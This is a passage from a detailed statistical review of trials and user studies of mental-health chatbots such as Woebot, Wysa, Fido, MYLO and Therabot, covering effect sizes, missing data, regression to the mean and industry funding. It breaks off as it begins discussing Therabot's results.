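In the summer of 2020, Prochaska, Vogel and colleagues tested a version of Woebot for people who drank too much or misused drugs (*A randomized controlled trial of a therapeutic relational agent*, 2021). They randomised 180 American adults to eight weeks of the program or to a waiting list. The Woebot group did better on the primary outcome, how often people drank or took drugs. Depression and anxiety were secondary outcomes.

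The researchers measured depression with the PHQ-8, which is the PHQ-9 without the question about suicide. Depression scores fell by 1.6 points with Woebot and by 1.7 points on the waiting list (P = .854). Anxiety scores fell by 1.6 points with Woebot and by 0.7 points on the waiting list (P = .278). Neither difference was close to significant.

An earlier pilot of the same program, *A therapeutic relational agent for reducing problematic substance use* (2021), had no control group. Participants' depression and anxiety improved significantly, which the paper listed among the program's promising results. In the randomised trial, people still waiting for Woebot improved just as much on depression, so the improvement in the pilot may have had little to do with the program.

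Prochaska and colleagues call the mood result a "failure to replicate". They suggest this happened because the participants had milder symptoms than in earlier studies and because the trial took place in an unusual period, as services were gradually reopening during the pandemic. Mild symptoms leave less room for improvement, but almost half of these participants had moderate or severe depressive symptoms at the start. The pandemic affected both groups, so it could hide an effect of Woebot only if it helped the waiting group more. A simpler explanation may be that the lessons did little for mood because they dealt largely with cravings and substance use.

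The paper's abstract puts more weight on the finding that people who cut down on drinking or drugs also tended to become less depressed. This correlation was weak (*r* = .26) and covered the whole sample, including people on the waiting list, so it does not show that Woebot improved anyone's mood. Some people may have drunk less because they felt better.

The US National Institute on Drug Abuse funded the trial through a small-business grant, and four of the nine authors worked for Woebot Health. The trial found no difference in anxiety or depression, but in its announcement, *New RCT Shows Woebot Reduced Problematic Substance Use Occasions By One Third*, the company wrote that its approach "doesn't just work for people struggling with anxiety and depression".

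### Woebot for new mothers

Researchers have tested Woebot in at least three randomised trials with women who had recently given birth. In one, which Woebot Health lists as completed, 83 women with postpartum depression got either the chatbot or an educational app without CBT or conversation. In a Stanford trial, *Feasibility and impact of a mental health chatbot on postpartum mental health* (Suharwardy, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023), the comparison group got usual care. The mothers answered questionnaires in hospital after the birth and again six weeks later.

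*Efficacy of an Automated Conversational Agent on Postpartum Mental Health*, a poster by Gunaseelan, Ramachandran and colleagues, covers the 152 women who completed the trial. Their average PHQ-9 score fell from 4.41 to 3.09 with Woebot and from 3.36 to 3.23 with usual care. The Woebot group improved more, but it started about a point higher, and the two groups ended 0.14 points apart. Both averages were below the cut-off for mild depression throughout, which left little room for improvement.

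*Woebot for Postpartum Mood and Anxiety* (Ajayi, Kueper and colleagues, October 2026), the largest of these trials, recruited American women within three months of giving birth and gave them either eight weeks of an adapted Woebot or a place on a waiting list. The analysis included 267 women. The main outcomes were whether the mothers found the program practical, acceptable and satisfactory, and it scored well on these.

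The researchers tested for an effect on depression among the 97 women who had at least mild symptoms at the start. Over eight weeks, the average PHQ-8 score fell by 0.7 points with Woebot and did not change on the waiting list. The difference was not significant (effect size 0.16). Nearly the same proportion of each group improved by at least four points (9 of 48 women with Woebot and 9 of 49 on the waiting list).

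The result looks better among those who followed the protocol, with an effect size of 0.57, but it was still not significant after correction for multiple tests. To count as having followed the protocol, women in the Woebot group had to open the app at least once a week in half of the weeks, while women on the waiting list had no such requirement. The comparison is therefore between the more persistent half of the Woebot group and a waiting list that was not selected for persistence, and persistent people may do better anyway.

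The Woebot group did significantly better only on stress, by 1.59 points on a 40-point scale. Ajayi and her co-authors treat this result as exploratory. Their 95% confidence intervals also look strange, because those for stress, anxiety, postnatal depression and bonding with the baby are all about 1.7 points wide, although the mothers' stress scores varied far more than their bonding scores. If the correct interval for stress is wider, the difference may not be significant.

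These results do not rule out a benefit for depression. After adjusting for the women's backgrounds, Ajayi and colleagues estimated a benefit of 1 point, with a 95% confidence interval from a benefit of 2.7 points to a harm of 0.7 points. The 2.5-point gap from the student trial falls just inside that range. The interval might have been narrower if the trial had reached its target of 450 women, but the sponsor ended enrolment after 296 had consented. It explained that the sample was already diverse enough and that it wanted results sooner. The registry entry, *W-PPMA for Postpartum Mothers*, lists Woebot Health as the sponsor and the trial as terminated.

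In the abstract they submitted in March 2025, Ajayi and colleagues wrote that the program showed "modest preliminary efficacy in reducing depressive symptoms". They dropped that phrase from the published abstract, and in the article they describe the effect as small and nonsignificant. They still write that the 2017 student trial showed that Woebot reduces anxiety, although anxiety in that trial also fell with the e-book.

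Woebot may help people who are fairly depressed and use it daily, which could explain why the student trial's results differed from later ones, but the substance-use trial is some evidence against this. The students began with PHQ-9 scores of around 14 and used Woebot almost every day, while the new mothers in the 2026 trial had milder symptoms and opened the app on a median of 9 days out of 56. In the substance-use trial, people who registered with the app used it on about 35 days on average, yet their group's depression scores fell no further than those of the people on the waiting list.

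## Are scripted chatbots better than a diary, a self-help book or a human-led group?

Five trials compared scripted chatbots with ELIZA, a mood diary, a self-help book or a therapy group led by a clinician. None found that the chatbot relieved depression or distress significantly more than the alternative. But none had an untreated group, and most were too small to show that the alternatives were as good as the chatbot.

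### Against ELIZA and a mood diary

*Can robots do therapy?* (Eltahawy, Essig and colleagues, 2024) used the same questionnaires and two-week period as the 2017 Woebot trial, but added two groups. Students who said they had anxiety or depression each got Woebot, ELIZA, the mood-diary app Daylio or reading material about depression. ELIZA offers conversation without lessons or exercises, so if the CBT in Woebot is what helps, Woebot should do better.

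Mad in America, a website critical of mainstream psychiatry, reports that the researchers found no difference between the Woebot, ELIZA, Daylio and reading groups in depression, anxiety, or pleasant or unpleasant feelings. They had recruited 120 students, but many dropped out or left questionnaires unfinished, so the analysis covered only 65: 18 with Woebot, 18 with ELIZA, 15 with Daylio and 14 with the reading material.

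On average, the students improved. Within each group, the researchers found significant improvements on all four scores with ELIZA, on depression and unpleasant feelings with Daylio, on anxiety alone with Woebot, and on none with the reading material. But in groups of 14 to 18 people, a couple of students can determine whether a change reaches significance, so these results don't show that ELIZA, a program from 1966, outperformed Woebot. Comparing the groups directly is a fairer test.

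That comparison was weak too, because the groups were small. By the standard calculation, a trial needs nearly 400 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a small effect of 0.2. With 18 Woebot users and 14 readers, the effect would have to be about 1.0 for the same chance. If Woebot's true advantage over reading was 0.44, as in the 2017 trial, Eltahawy and colleagues had less than a one-in-four chance of detecting it, so their result contradicts the earlier one less than it seems to. A trial of this size can easily miss a large difference, which weakens Mad in America's claim that the differences between the groups were extremely small.

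Researchers at the University of Manchester had already compared ELIZA with a scripted program called MYLO (Manage Your Life Online). MYLO asks questions, such as why a feeling is important to the user, that are intended to help people see a problem differently. In the first trial, Gaffney and colleagues' *Manage Your Life Online (MYLO)* (2014), 48 students each used one of the two programs in a laboratory. Distress fell with both, and MYLO's advantage had an effect size of 0.31.

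Bird, Mansell and colleagues (2018), in *Manage Your Life Online*, then ran the comparison online. They analysed data from 171 students and staff, who had each used one of the programs once to discuss a problem that was bothering them.

| Score | Program | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distress about the problem (0 to 10) | MYLO | 6.42 | 5.12 | 4.29 |
| | ELIZA | 6.34 | 5.47 | 4.78 |
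| Depression over the past week | MYLO | 11.76 | 10.00 | 9.34 |
| | ELIZA | 9.61 | 8.60 | 7.48 |

Only 67 people answered again after two weeks. For the other 104, Bird and colleagues reused the scores from straight after the session, which assumes that those scores stayed the same.

MYLO users rated their program as more helpful than ELIZA users rated theirs, and spent an average of 13 minutes with it, compared with 5 minutes for ELIZA. But neither distress nor depression fell significantly more with MYLO.

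The depression scores also show why an improvement in both groups is weak evidence that both programs work. The questionnaire covers the past seven days, and people filled it in before and after talking to a program for a few minutes. Their average score fell by 1.8 points with MYLO and 1.0 with ELIZA. The week they were rating had hardly changed, so they may have viewed it more positively or just answered differently the second time.

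Bird and colleagues hoped to confirm the 0.31 advantage from the laboratory trial. A simple comparison of final scores would need about 330 people for an 80% chance of detecting an effect that size. With the trial's 171 people, the chance was about 50%. They calculated that they needed only 104, presumably because they planned to measure each person several times.

Pooling the two trials does little to show whether MYLO or ELIZA is better for depression. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion*, estimated an effect of 0.17 in ELIZA's favour. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects compatible with the data, ran from 0.58 in MYLO's favour to 0.91 in ELIZA's. Even the small difference in ELIZA's favour may reflect how depressed the groups were at the start, because Shao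 and colleagues compared scores after the session, and in the online trial the MYLO group was more depressed to begin with.

### Against a self-help book

Fido is a Polish chatbot that helps users recognise and question thinking errors. Its developers at SWPS University tested it against seven chapters of *Mind Over Mood*, a CBT workbook. Because the book contains exercises as well as information, it was a much tougher comparison than the e-book in the 2017 Woebot trial.

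Karkosz, Szymański and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of a Web-based and Mobile Therapy Chatbot*, randomly assigned 81 adults under 36 with at least mild symptoms of depression or anxiety to the chatbot Fido or a self-help book. They expected Fido to do better, but found no significant difference between the groups in depression, anxiety or life satisfaction, all of which improved in both. Over two weeks, the average score on the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire, fell from 9.97 to 7.64 with Fido and from 11.87 to 9.11 with the book. A month later, the averages were 7.22 and 9.50. The improvement since the start of the trial was about 0.4 points larger with the book at two weeks and about 0.4 points larger with Fido at the follow-up.

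By a rough calculation from the published figures, the true difference in PHQ-9 improvement at two weeks could be anywhere from about 1.3 points in Fido's favour to about 2 points in the book's. Some differences in that range would matter to a clinic choosing between the two.

Fido users reported spending 79 minutes on the program, while readers reported 118 minutes on the book. Karkosz and colleagues count this as a benefit of Fido because its users improved by a similar amount in less time, but that holds only if the program caused the improvement.

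The researchers acknowledge that both groups may have improved through the passage of time or regression to the mean, but they point out that average depression scores hardly changed between the screening questionnaire and the start of the trial, when regression to the mean should already have begun. This is a reasonable argument, but the improvement could also have come from expecting help, or from the regular emails asking people how much they had used their program or book.

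### What a tie can mean

When a chatbot does no better or worse than an active control in a trial, both may have worked. Neither may have worked, and symptom scores may have fallen because people were recovering anyway or expected to feel better. Or one may have worked better, but the trial was too small to show it.

An untreated group helps distinguish between two effective treatments and two ineffective ones. Suppose Karkosz and colleagues had added a waiting list. If its average PHQ-9 score had stayed the same while Fido users and readers each improved by about 2.5 points, both treatments would look effective. If people on the waiting list had improved by the same amount, neither treatment would look effective. This second outcome is plausible because patients in the NHS trial of Wysa improved just as much without the app.

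Karkosz and colleagues conclude that Fido "provided sufficient help" to reduce symptoms, but they could not establish this because their trial had no untreated group. Bird and colleagues are more careful about MYLO, saying they cannot rule out spontaneous recovery.

A trial can rule out an important difference between a chatbot and a book only if it has enough participants for a narrow confidence interval. Adding an untreated group would not make up for having too few participants.

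### How a non-inferiority trial works

Eltahawy and her co-authors argue that developers should show that a chatbot is at least as good as existing psychotherapy before offering it as an effective treatment. Researchers usually test this with a non-inferiority trial. Before it starts, they choose a margin, the largest shortfall they would accept in the new treatment. They then check whether the confidence interval for the difference between the treatments rules out a shortfall that large.

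Suppose a trial compares a chatbot with group therapy, and the researchers choose a margin of 2 points on a depression scale. Here are three possible results, where a positive difference means that the chatbot group ended up more depressed:

| Difference at the end | 95% confidence interval | Ordinary test | Non-inferior with a margin of 2? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −2.1 to 2.7 | No significant difference | Not shown |
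| 0.3 | −0.9 to 1.5 | No significant difference | Yes |
| 1.2 | 0.6 to 1.8 | Chatbot significantly worse | Yes |

The top row shows a typical small trial that found no clear difference. The chatbot might be 2.7 points worse, so the trial has not shown that it is good enough. In the bottom row, the chatbot is clearly worse, but by less than the margin the researchers chose to tolerate. "Non-inferior" therefore means "not worse by more than the margin", not "equal".

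The margin also has to be smaller than the benefit of the established treatment. If group therapy lowers scores by 3 points more than no treatment, a chatbot that is worse by less than the 2-point margin must still provide more than 1 point of benefit. But if the benefit of group therapy is only 1.5 points, a chatbot with no effect would be 1.5 points worse, and a large trial would find it non-inferior.

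### Against a clinician-led group

Woebot Health and a children's hospital in Norfolk, Virginia, ran a trial of this kind with W-GenZD, a version of Woebot for adolescents. Robinson, Williams and colleagues presented the results on a conference poster in 2023. The full paper, *A Relational Agent Intervention for Adolescents Seeking Mental Health Treatment* (Gleason, Flom and colleagues, February 2025), covers 141 patients aged 13 to 17 who had come to the hospital with depression or anxiety. Woebot Health funded the trial and employed most of the authors.

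For four weeks, 71 of the adolescents had Woebot, and the other 70 had a place in a CBT skills group that met by video for an hour a week. A licensed clinician taught the group to challenge negative thoughts, handle emotions and solve problems. The average PHQ-8 score fell from 10.65 to 8.75 in the Woebot group and from 11.16 to 9.42 in the CBT group.

The Woebot group finished 0.67 points lower, although most of that gap existed at the start. The confidence interval ran from 2.30 points in Woebot's favour to 0.96 points in the CBT group's favour. (The abstract gives 0.82, apparently by mistake.) The margin was 2 points, so Woebot met the criterion for non-inferiority.

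The trial had fewer participants than the 260 planned in its protocol, which Chiauzzi, Robinson and colleagues published under the same main title in 2023. Gleason and colleagues point out that the shortfall made non-inferiority harder to show, because a smaller sample widens the interval.

Missing data are a bigger concern, because 40 of the 141 adolescents had no complete PHQ-8 score at the end. For 12 of them, this was because an automatic reminder failed to go out. The poster described its analysis as intention-to-treat but left out everyone without a final score. The paper includes all 141 by estimating the missing scores. Gleason and colleagues averaged five estimates for each missing score and then treated the average as a real score, which makes the interval too narrow. But when they analysed only the adolescents with complete scores, the upper limit was 0.56, also well below 2. The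 conclusion that Woebot was less than 2 points worse than this CBT group seems sound.

It is much less clear that the CBT group itself did any good. The protocol took the 2-point margin from a trial that compared two established therapies in depressed adults. The CBT group at the hospital improved by only 1.74 points, so even if the sessions caused all of that improvement, a program that did nothing would have finished within the margin.

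Some of the improvement would probably have happened anyway. In Prochaska and colleagues' substance-use trial, adults on the waiting list improved by 1.7 points on the same scale in eight weeks. They are not a proper control group for American teenagers, but a change of this size can occur without treatment.

Woebot did better than the margin required, since the interval rules out its being more than about 1 point worse than CBT. If the CBT group's true benefit was 1.5 points, Woebot must have had some benefit too. Gleason and colleagues also cite reviews in which short courses of CBT helped adolescents, sometimes within three sessions. However, the hospital normally offered six sessions and cut the course to four to match the length of the app course. The researchers acknowledge that this could increase the risk of a false positive result.

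Gleason and colleagues conclude that the app is "feasible and efficacious", but to show efficacy they would have needed an untreated group, or a CBT group whose benefit earlier trials had measured under similar conditions. Woebot Health began a trial comparing the adolescent app with an educational app, but trials.co's *Digital Therapeutic vs Educational App for Depression Among Adolescents* lists it as terminated.

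There is little other evidence on young patients. *Digital Conversational Agents for the Mental Health of Treatment-Seeking Youth* (Hawke, Hou and colleagues, 2025) found only three randomised trials. All three apparently tested versions of Woebot, and one was the 2017 student trial.

### Does a cheap program have to be better?

Defenders of chatbots can reply that a program can be useful without outperforming a clinician. There are too few clinicians, many adolescents wait months for care, and an app can help them at any hour while they wait. Mary Margaret Gleason, who led the hospital trial, makes this argument in Woebot Health's 2023 press release, *First Randomized Controlled Trial Comparing Woebot to Clinician-Led Psychotherapy*. If the app and the CBT group produce similar results, a hospital could offer the app to patients with milder symptoms and reserve its clinicians for those who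 need them most.

The trial offers some support for this view. In the app group, 93% of adolescents used the app in at least two of the four weeks, while 81% of the CBT group attended at least two sessions. Some families turned down the trial because the adolescents were tired of video calls, and three adolescents withdrew after getting a place in the CBT group.

But Woebot may save less of clinicians' time than it seems to. The protocol allowed up to ten adolescents in a group session, so a full group would take only 24 minutes of a clinician's time per adolescent over the whole course, not counting preparation. Clinicians were also on call around the clock during the trial in case an adolescent wrote something worrying to Woebot. The program raised three alerts, including one about "dyed" hair, and all were false alarms.

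The argument from cost also applies to cheaper alternatives to these chatbots. If a tie with a therapy group is enough to justify using Woebot, then a tie with Fido is enough to justify using a workbook, and a tie with MYLO is enough to justify using ELIZA. A clinic that accepts this reasoning might hand out copies of *Mind Over Mood* instead of offering a chatbot.

The best argument for the chatbot is probably that many people would never finish the book. A chatbot can send reminders and offer a few minutes of work at a time, whereas the readers in the Polish trial were paid and got regular emails about their progress. If neither group had that encouragement, the chatbot might well do better, but its advantage would then be in getting people to do the exercises. Testing this would take a trial in which researchers left both groups alone for a few months.

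## What do Wysa's user data and its NHS trial show?

Studies of people who downloaded Wysa have found that frequent users improve more than occasional ones, but people who keep using an app may differ in other ways from people who don't. Randomised trials avoid this problem. One in Canada found that Wysa did better than no treatment. An NHS trial found no difference, but was too small to rule out a useful difference. A larger trial at Harvard finished in 2022, but its results seem never to have been published.

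### The 2018 user study

Inkster and colleagues analysed data that Wysa collected between July and September 2017. The app gave its users the PHQ-9, the nine-question depression scale, when they started and again two weeks or more later. Among the anonymous users who answered it exactly twice, the researchers selected the 129 who first scored 6, the maximum, on the opening two questions, which meant they had reported both low mood and loss of interest nearly every day.

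The researchers then divided them by how much they had used the app. The 108 "high users" had used it at least once between the two questionnaires. The 21 "low users" had used it only on the days they answered those questionnaires.

| | High users (108) | Low users (21) |
|---|---|---|
| Average PHQ-9 score, first time | 18.92 | 19.86 |
| Average PHQ-9 score, second time | 13.07 | 16.33 |
| Average improvement | 5.84 | 3.52 |
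| Standard deviation of the improvement | 6.66 | 6.15 |
| Median improvement | 6 | 2 |

High users improved by 2.3 points more on average, and Inkster and colleagues report the difference as significant (P = .03). They used a Mann-Whitney test, which ranks everyone's improvement and checks whether one group tends to rank higher. Their test statistic, U = 835.5, gives a P value of about .06 on the usual two-sided test, which allows for a difference in either direction. That is not significant at the conventional .05 level. The published .03 fits a one-sided test, which looks only for a difference in favour of the high users.

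A one-sided test is legitimate if researchers commit to it in advance, but this study had no public registration in which to do so. An ordinary *t* test on the averages in the table gives a P of about .14. The paper also reports a *t* test with P = .028, but after the researchers had removed outliers.

The result weakened when Inkster and colleagues included people with slightly lower scores. P rose to .06 with a threshold of 5 on the first two questions, and to .09 with a threshold of 4. If Wysa had helped the additional users just as much, the larger sample should have made the difference clearer. The researchers suggest that the app works best for people with severe symptoms, or that some of the additional users were not unwell and added noise. The first result may also have been partly luck.

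### What the effect size of 0.63 means

The study's abstract reports a "moderate effect size of 0.63", and a later review, *Evaluating the Potential and Pitfalls of AI-Powered Conversational Agents*, repeats the figure without explaining it. The 0.63 is the chance that a randomly chosen high user improved more than a randomly chosen low user, not a *d* (a difference in standard deviations).

The Mann-Whitney test compares each high user with each low user, which makes 108 × 21 = 2,268 pairs. The low user improved more in 835.5 of these pairs, counting each tie as half.

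1 − (835.5 ÷ 2,268) = 0.63

When a high user was paired with a low user, the high user did better in about 63 pairs out of 100. If use made no difference, the figure would be about 50.

The averages in the table give *d* directly. The standard deviation across the two groups is about 6.6 points, so:

*d* = (5.84 − 3.52) ÷ 6.6 ≈ 0.35

Inkster and colleagues instead converted 0.63 into a *d* of 0.47. The conversion assumes improvements follow a bell curve with the same spread in both groups. These data evidently don't fit that pattern well, since the medians are 4 points apart and the averages only 2.3. Both figures are defensible, but 0.35 is the one to compare with a *d* calculated from averages.

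The researchers point out that 0.47 is close to the 0.44 from the 2017 Woebot trial. The resemblance means little, because the Woebot trial assigned people to the chatbot at random, whereas Wysa's users put themselves into the high or low group.

### Why the low users improved too

The low users' scores fell by 3.5 points even though they had not opened the app between the two questionnaires. Inkster and colleagues attribute this to regression to the mean and suspect it also contributed to the high users' improvement.

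A PHQ-9 score depends partly on how depressed someone usually is and partly on how the past two weeks went. Researchers who select people with very high scores will pick many who have just had an unusually bad two weeks, and their next two weeks will probably be closer to normal for them. This study selected people who had the maximum score on the first two questions, so the average for those questions could only stay the same or fall.

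A simple formula gives the size of the effect:

expected second score = average of all users + *r* × (first score − average of all users)

Here *r* is the correlation between scores taken two weeks apart. Suppose, for illustration, that the average score across all Wysa users is 12 and that *r* is 0.6. We would then expect a group that starts at 19 to score 12 + 0.6 × 7 = 16.2 the second time, a fall of almost 3 points, even though nobody's usual level of depression has changed.

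People also recover from bad events. In this study, 116 of the 129 users told the app about a recent major event or change, and 11 of them mentioned a break-up. Someone who downloads an app in the week of a break-up may well feel better two weeks later without any help. That recovery would be real, not regression to the mean, but Wysa would not have caused it either.

The high users' fall of 5.84 points is therefore weak evidence on its own. Inkster and colleagues accept this and use the low users to estimate how much improvement would have happened anyway, though they concede that the low users are not a full control group. The comparison still accounts for regression to the mean fairly well. The low users started about a point higher, so regression alone should have made them improve slightly more than the high users, but they improved less.

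### Why use is not a dose

Researchers in a drug trial decide how much of the drug each patient gets, but Wysa's users decided for themselves how often to open the app. Whatever influenced that decision may also have influenced their mood. A change in mood can also lead to a change in use, because a person who is starting to recover has more energy for exercises, while someone who is getting worse may give up on them.

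High users may also have been more motivated, or may have started therapy at the same time. Inkster and colleagues had no information about users' age, gender, income or other treatment, so they could not adjust for them. The low users had left the app alone for two weeks or more and then come back, possibly because they felt bad again.

The researchers reply that both groups used the app at the start and end of the period, so they should have had similar expectations of it. But people who expect an app to help are surely more likely to open it.

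A randomised trial of a different app suggests that more use may not bring more benefit. Angelucci, Fábregas and Vazquez (2026), in *The Well-Being Effects of Digital Mental Health Care*, gave half of 1,964 Mexican women free access to Mindsurf, an app with a CBT chatbot. Access improved their mental health. The researchers also randomly assigned some of these women to keep the app for six months instead of three. The extension raised use by 39% but brought no further benefit, and the women who improved most were not the heaviest users. If Wysa works in the same way, comparing high and low users could understate its effect, because the low users may have got most of the benefit on their first day.

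The 2018 study also left out everyone who did not answer the questionnaire a second time. Some of them presumably deleted Wysa because it didn't help, and others because they felt better. Nobody knows which group was larger, so the average improvement among those who answered twice could be higher or lower than the average among everyone who tried the app.

All three authors disclosed ties to Wysa. Sarda was an employee, Subramanian a paid consultant and Inkster a scientific adviser. The company supplied the data and paid the publication fees. They are fairly open about the study's weaknesses, including the lack of randomisation and the small, uneven groups, and describe the findings as preliminary.

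### Later studies of users

*Understanding the impact of an AI-enabled conversational agent mobile app* (2023), by researchers at Wysa and the University of Cambridge, repeated the comparison among women who had told the app about a pregnancy, a birth or a related event. Of Wysa's 380,500 users during the study period in 2019, 5,373 had used a relevant keyword, and only 51 women met all the conditions for the analysis, which included answering the PHQ-9 twice within two to five weeks.

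The average score fell from 15.8 to 13.8 among the 28 more engaged women and rose from 16.2 to 17.7 among the 23 less engaged women. The difference was significant (P = .004, this time on a two-sided test), and the chance that a more engaged woman improved more than a less engaged one was 0.74.

That is a stronger result than in 2018, but nearly half of the gap comes from the less engaged women getting worse. Wysa might have protected the more engaged women from a similar decline, but it is equally plausible that women who were becoming more depressed, some of them with a new baby, no longer had time for the app.

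The definition of high use had also changed. The more engaged women had used Wysa on at least 40% of the days between questionnaires, so someone who opened it once in that time would have counted as a high user in 2018 but as less engaged in 2023. Because researchers can set this threshold at different levels, they need to choose it before they see the results, and this study was not in a public registry either.

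Other studies have no comparison group at all. In *Understanding People With Chronic Pain*, Meheli, Sinha and Kadaba (2022) report that the average PHQ-9 score of users with chronic pain fell from 13.22 to 10.03 between their first and last assessments, an effect size of 0.60. *Understanding Digital Mental Health Needs and Usage* covers 2,061 people who scored 10 or more during the pandemic and answered again within a month. A sample that large gives a precise average, but the researchers again selected people for high scores, and a larger sample does not reduce the resulting regression to the mean.

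Wysa has continued this approach in the NHS. ISRCTN's *The benefits of using digital technology (the Wysa app and AI chatbot)* (2023), an entry in a public registry of studies, describes an evaluation in Dorset that the company sponsored and funded. One of its hypotheses is that patients who use the app more often will improve more. The study has no randomised control group, so such a result would be as hard to explain as the 2018 paper's. The study was due to end in December 2025, and the entry lists no results.

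### The NHS trial

The trial by Meinert and colleagues, published in March 2026, was much better designed. The researchers registered it before recruitment began, with the PHQ-9 score at twelve weeks as the primary outcome. A computer assigned patients from three Talking Therapies services in London, in a two-to-one ratio, either to Wysa straight away or to a control group that would get it three months later.

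The UK's National Institute for Health and Care Research funded the trial, according to ISRCTN's *Real-world investigation of the use of a mental health chatbot app* (2023). Wysa had some involvement, since Inkster was one of the authors and the authors' affiliations include the company.

The trial's weakness was recruitment:

| Stage | Patients |
|---|---|
| Planned | 480 |
| Screened | 2,161 |
| Invited | 625 |
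| Consented | 99 |
| Randomised | 76 |
| Analysed | 46 (30 with Wysa, 16 without) |

Slow approvals shortened the recruitment period from seven months to four and a half, and the funding had a fixed end date. Referrals also ran at about 800 a month instead of the expected 1,100. The trial was for patients waiting for care, and many became ineligible because the services saw them quickly. The researchers excluded anyone who scored above 15 on the PHQ-9 or the GAD-7, the anxiety scale, so the trial covered mild to moderate symptoms.

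| | Wysa, start | Wysa, 12 weeks | Control, start | Control, 12 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression (PHQ-9) | 11.9 | 9.28 | 11.0 | 8.41 |
| Anxiety (GAD-7) | 11.3 | 8.98 | 11.9 | 8.19 |

Depression scores fell by 2.62 points with Wysa and 2.59 points without it. Anxiety scores fell by 2.32 points with Wysa and 3.71 points without it, a difference that was not significant.

During the twelve weeks, patients in the control group had an average of 5.9 NHS therapy sessions, and those in the Wysa group had 5.7. The trial therefore tested whether Wysa adds anything to ordinary treatment, which is harder to show than a benefit over no treatment. The therapy and regression to the mean may explain part of the improvement in both groups.

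The control group's improvement helps in judging the studies that had no comparison group. Its effect size is about 0.6 when measured in the same way as the change among users with chronic pain. Patients who never had Wysa thus improved as much as the users whose improvement Meheli and her co-authors cite as evidence for the app, although the NHS patients had therapy and a longer follow-up.

### What the NHS trial could have missed

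An identical average improvement in two groups does not prove that Wysa has no effect, because with 46 patients the averages are imprecise. A rough margin of error needs an assumption about how much individual patients' changes varied. The standard deviations in the paper describe the scores at each point, not the changes. If the changes had a standard deviation of 5 points in each group, the margin would be about two standard errors:

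2 × 5 × √(1/30 + 1/16) ≈ 3.1 points

This also assumes that the 30 patients who dropped out would not have changed the result. Meinert and colleagues' own analysis, which adjusts for starting scores, gives almost the same margin. They estimate that the Wysa group ended 0.28 points more depressed than the control group, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.8 points better to 3.4 points worse.

The trial was designed to detect a benefit of 2 points, but that interval easily includes both a 2-point benefit and a 2-point harm. If the researchers had kept the 393 patients they needed, the margin of error would have been about 1.1 points, and a result near zero would have been real evidence against a useful effect.

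The two groups also differed, possibly because of chance or dropout. Patients in the Wysa group had been on the waiting list twice as long on average (87 days against 43), and 7 of the 30 were in the service's severe or very severe categories, compared with none of the 16 in the control group. Adjusting for waiting time, age, gender and ethnicity barely changed the estimate, but such adjustments are unreliable in a sample this small.

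Another 12 of the 30 patients in the Wysa group never used the app. The researchers rightly kept them in the analysis, because a health service needs to know what happens to everyone who is offered an app. But including them dilutes any effect on those who did use it. If Wysa lowered users' scores by 3 points and did nothing for the others, the group's average benefit would be only 1.8 points. The 18 patients who used Wysa had a median of 11 sessions, so the trial did not test heavy use.

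Meinert and colleagues conclude that there is "no evidence that Wysa treats depression in this study", and add that the small sample may be the reason. Both statements are fair. Their suggestion that a randomised trial may not be the ideal design for digital treatments is less convincing, because the trial's problems came from late approvals, a fixed end date and a shortage of eligible patients. A study without randomisation would have recruited more easily, but it would have had the same weakness as the studies of Wysa's users.

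### Randomised trials outside the NHS

The best result for Wysa comes from a Canadian trial, *Effectiveness of a Mental Health Chatbot for People With Chronic Diseases* (MacNeill, Doucet and Luke, 2024), which randomly assigned adults with arthritis or diabetes to either four weeks of Wysa or nothing. The trial used a modified version of the app with extra material on physical illness and no access to human therapists. The researchers randomised 79 people and analysed 68, 34 in each group.

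| Scale | Group | Start | Two weeks | Four weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression (PHQ-9) | Wysa | 8.65 | 7.18 | 5.26 |
| | No treatment | 7.82 | 7.41 | 7.56 |
| Anxiety (GAD-7) | Wysa | 7.44 | 5.85 | 4.74 |
| | No treatment | 6.09 | 6.32 | 6.56 |

Depression scores fell by 3.4 points with Wysa and by 0.3 points without it. The 3.1-point difference is about half a standard deviation, and the two groups' scores differed significantly in how they changed over time (P < .001). The result for anxiety was similar. Stress did not change significantly in either group.

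The untreated group's scores hardly changed, as one would expect if regression to the mean depends on selecting people for high scores. MacNeill and colleagues chose people for their physical illness and set no minimum depression score, so they had no reason to recruit people at an unusually bad moment. But the average participant had only mild depression, and anyone in ongoing treatment with a mental health professional was ineligible.

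Eight of the eleven people missing from the analysis had provided at least some data, but the researchers excluded them for missing data, failed quality checks or outlying scores. These exclusions involved a lot of discretion for a trial of this size. The Wysa group also got weekly reminders and knew they were testing an app, while the control group did not know the trial involved an app. MacNeill and colleagues acknowledge that a comparison with no treatment cannot show how much of the benefit was a placebo effect.

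A true benefit of 1 or 2 points could fit both the Canadian and NHS results. If individual changes again had a standard deviation of about 5 points, the Canadian estimate of 3.1 points has a margin of error of about 2.4 points either way. The results could also differ because Wysa helps people who have no other support but adds little for patients who are already seeing a therapist.

The Harvard trial might have helped settle this. According to MedPath's *iWellness Study to Evaluate a Mental Health App for Students*, a copy of the registry entry, the university randomly gave students with at least mild symptoms either Wysa or its own campus information app for eight weeks. The planned sample was large enough for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.4 on depression or anxiety. The campus app was a weak placebo because it had no exercises or conversation and all students could use it anyway,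 but at least both groups got an app.

BiotechHunter's *iWellness Study to Evaluate a Mental Health App for Students* lists the trial as completed on December 31, 2022, with 289 participants. That is more than four times as many as MacNeill and colleagues analysed and six times as many as in the NHS results. Almost four years later, no paper appears to have been published on how the students' depression or anxiety changed.

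## Do chatbots built on generative AI improve mood more?

Generative chatbots, which use a large language model to write each reply, have lowered depression scores in several trials compared with a waiting list or no treatment. Most of these trials were larger than those of Woebot and Wysa. It is less clear whether generative chatbots help more than scripted ones, because very few studies have compared the two directly.

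### Therabot against a waiting list

Therabot comes from a research centre at Dartmouth College in the United States. VTDigger's *Can a chatbot be a responsible therapist?* (2026) describes it as the first generative mental health chatbot to show clinical results in a published trial. That trial, reported in *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment* (Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues, 2025), used advertisements on Meta's platforms to recruit 210 adults with clinically significant symptoms of depression or generalised anxiety, or a high risk of an eating disorder. It randomly assigned 106 of them to Therabot for four weeks and 104 to a waiting list.

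Gallagher (2026), in *Generative AI Chatbot Shows No Postpartum Mental Health Benefit*, gives the average falls in depression scores:

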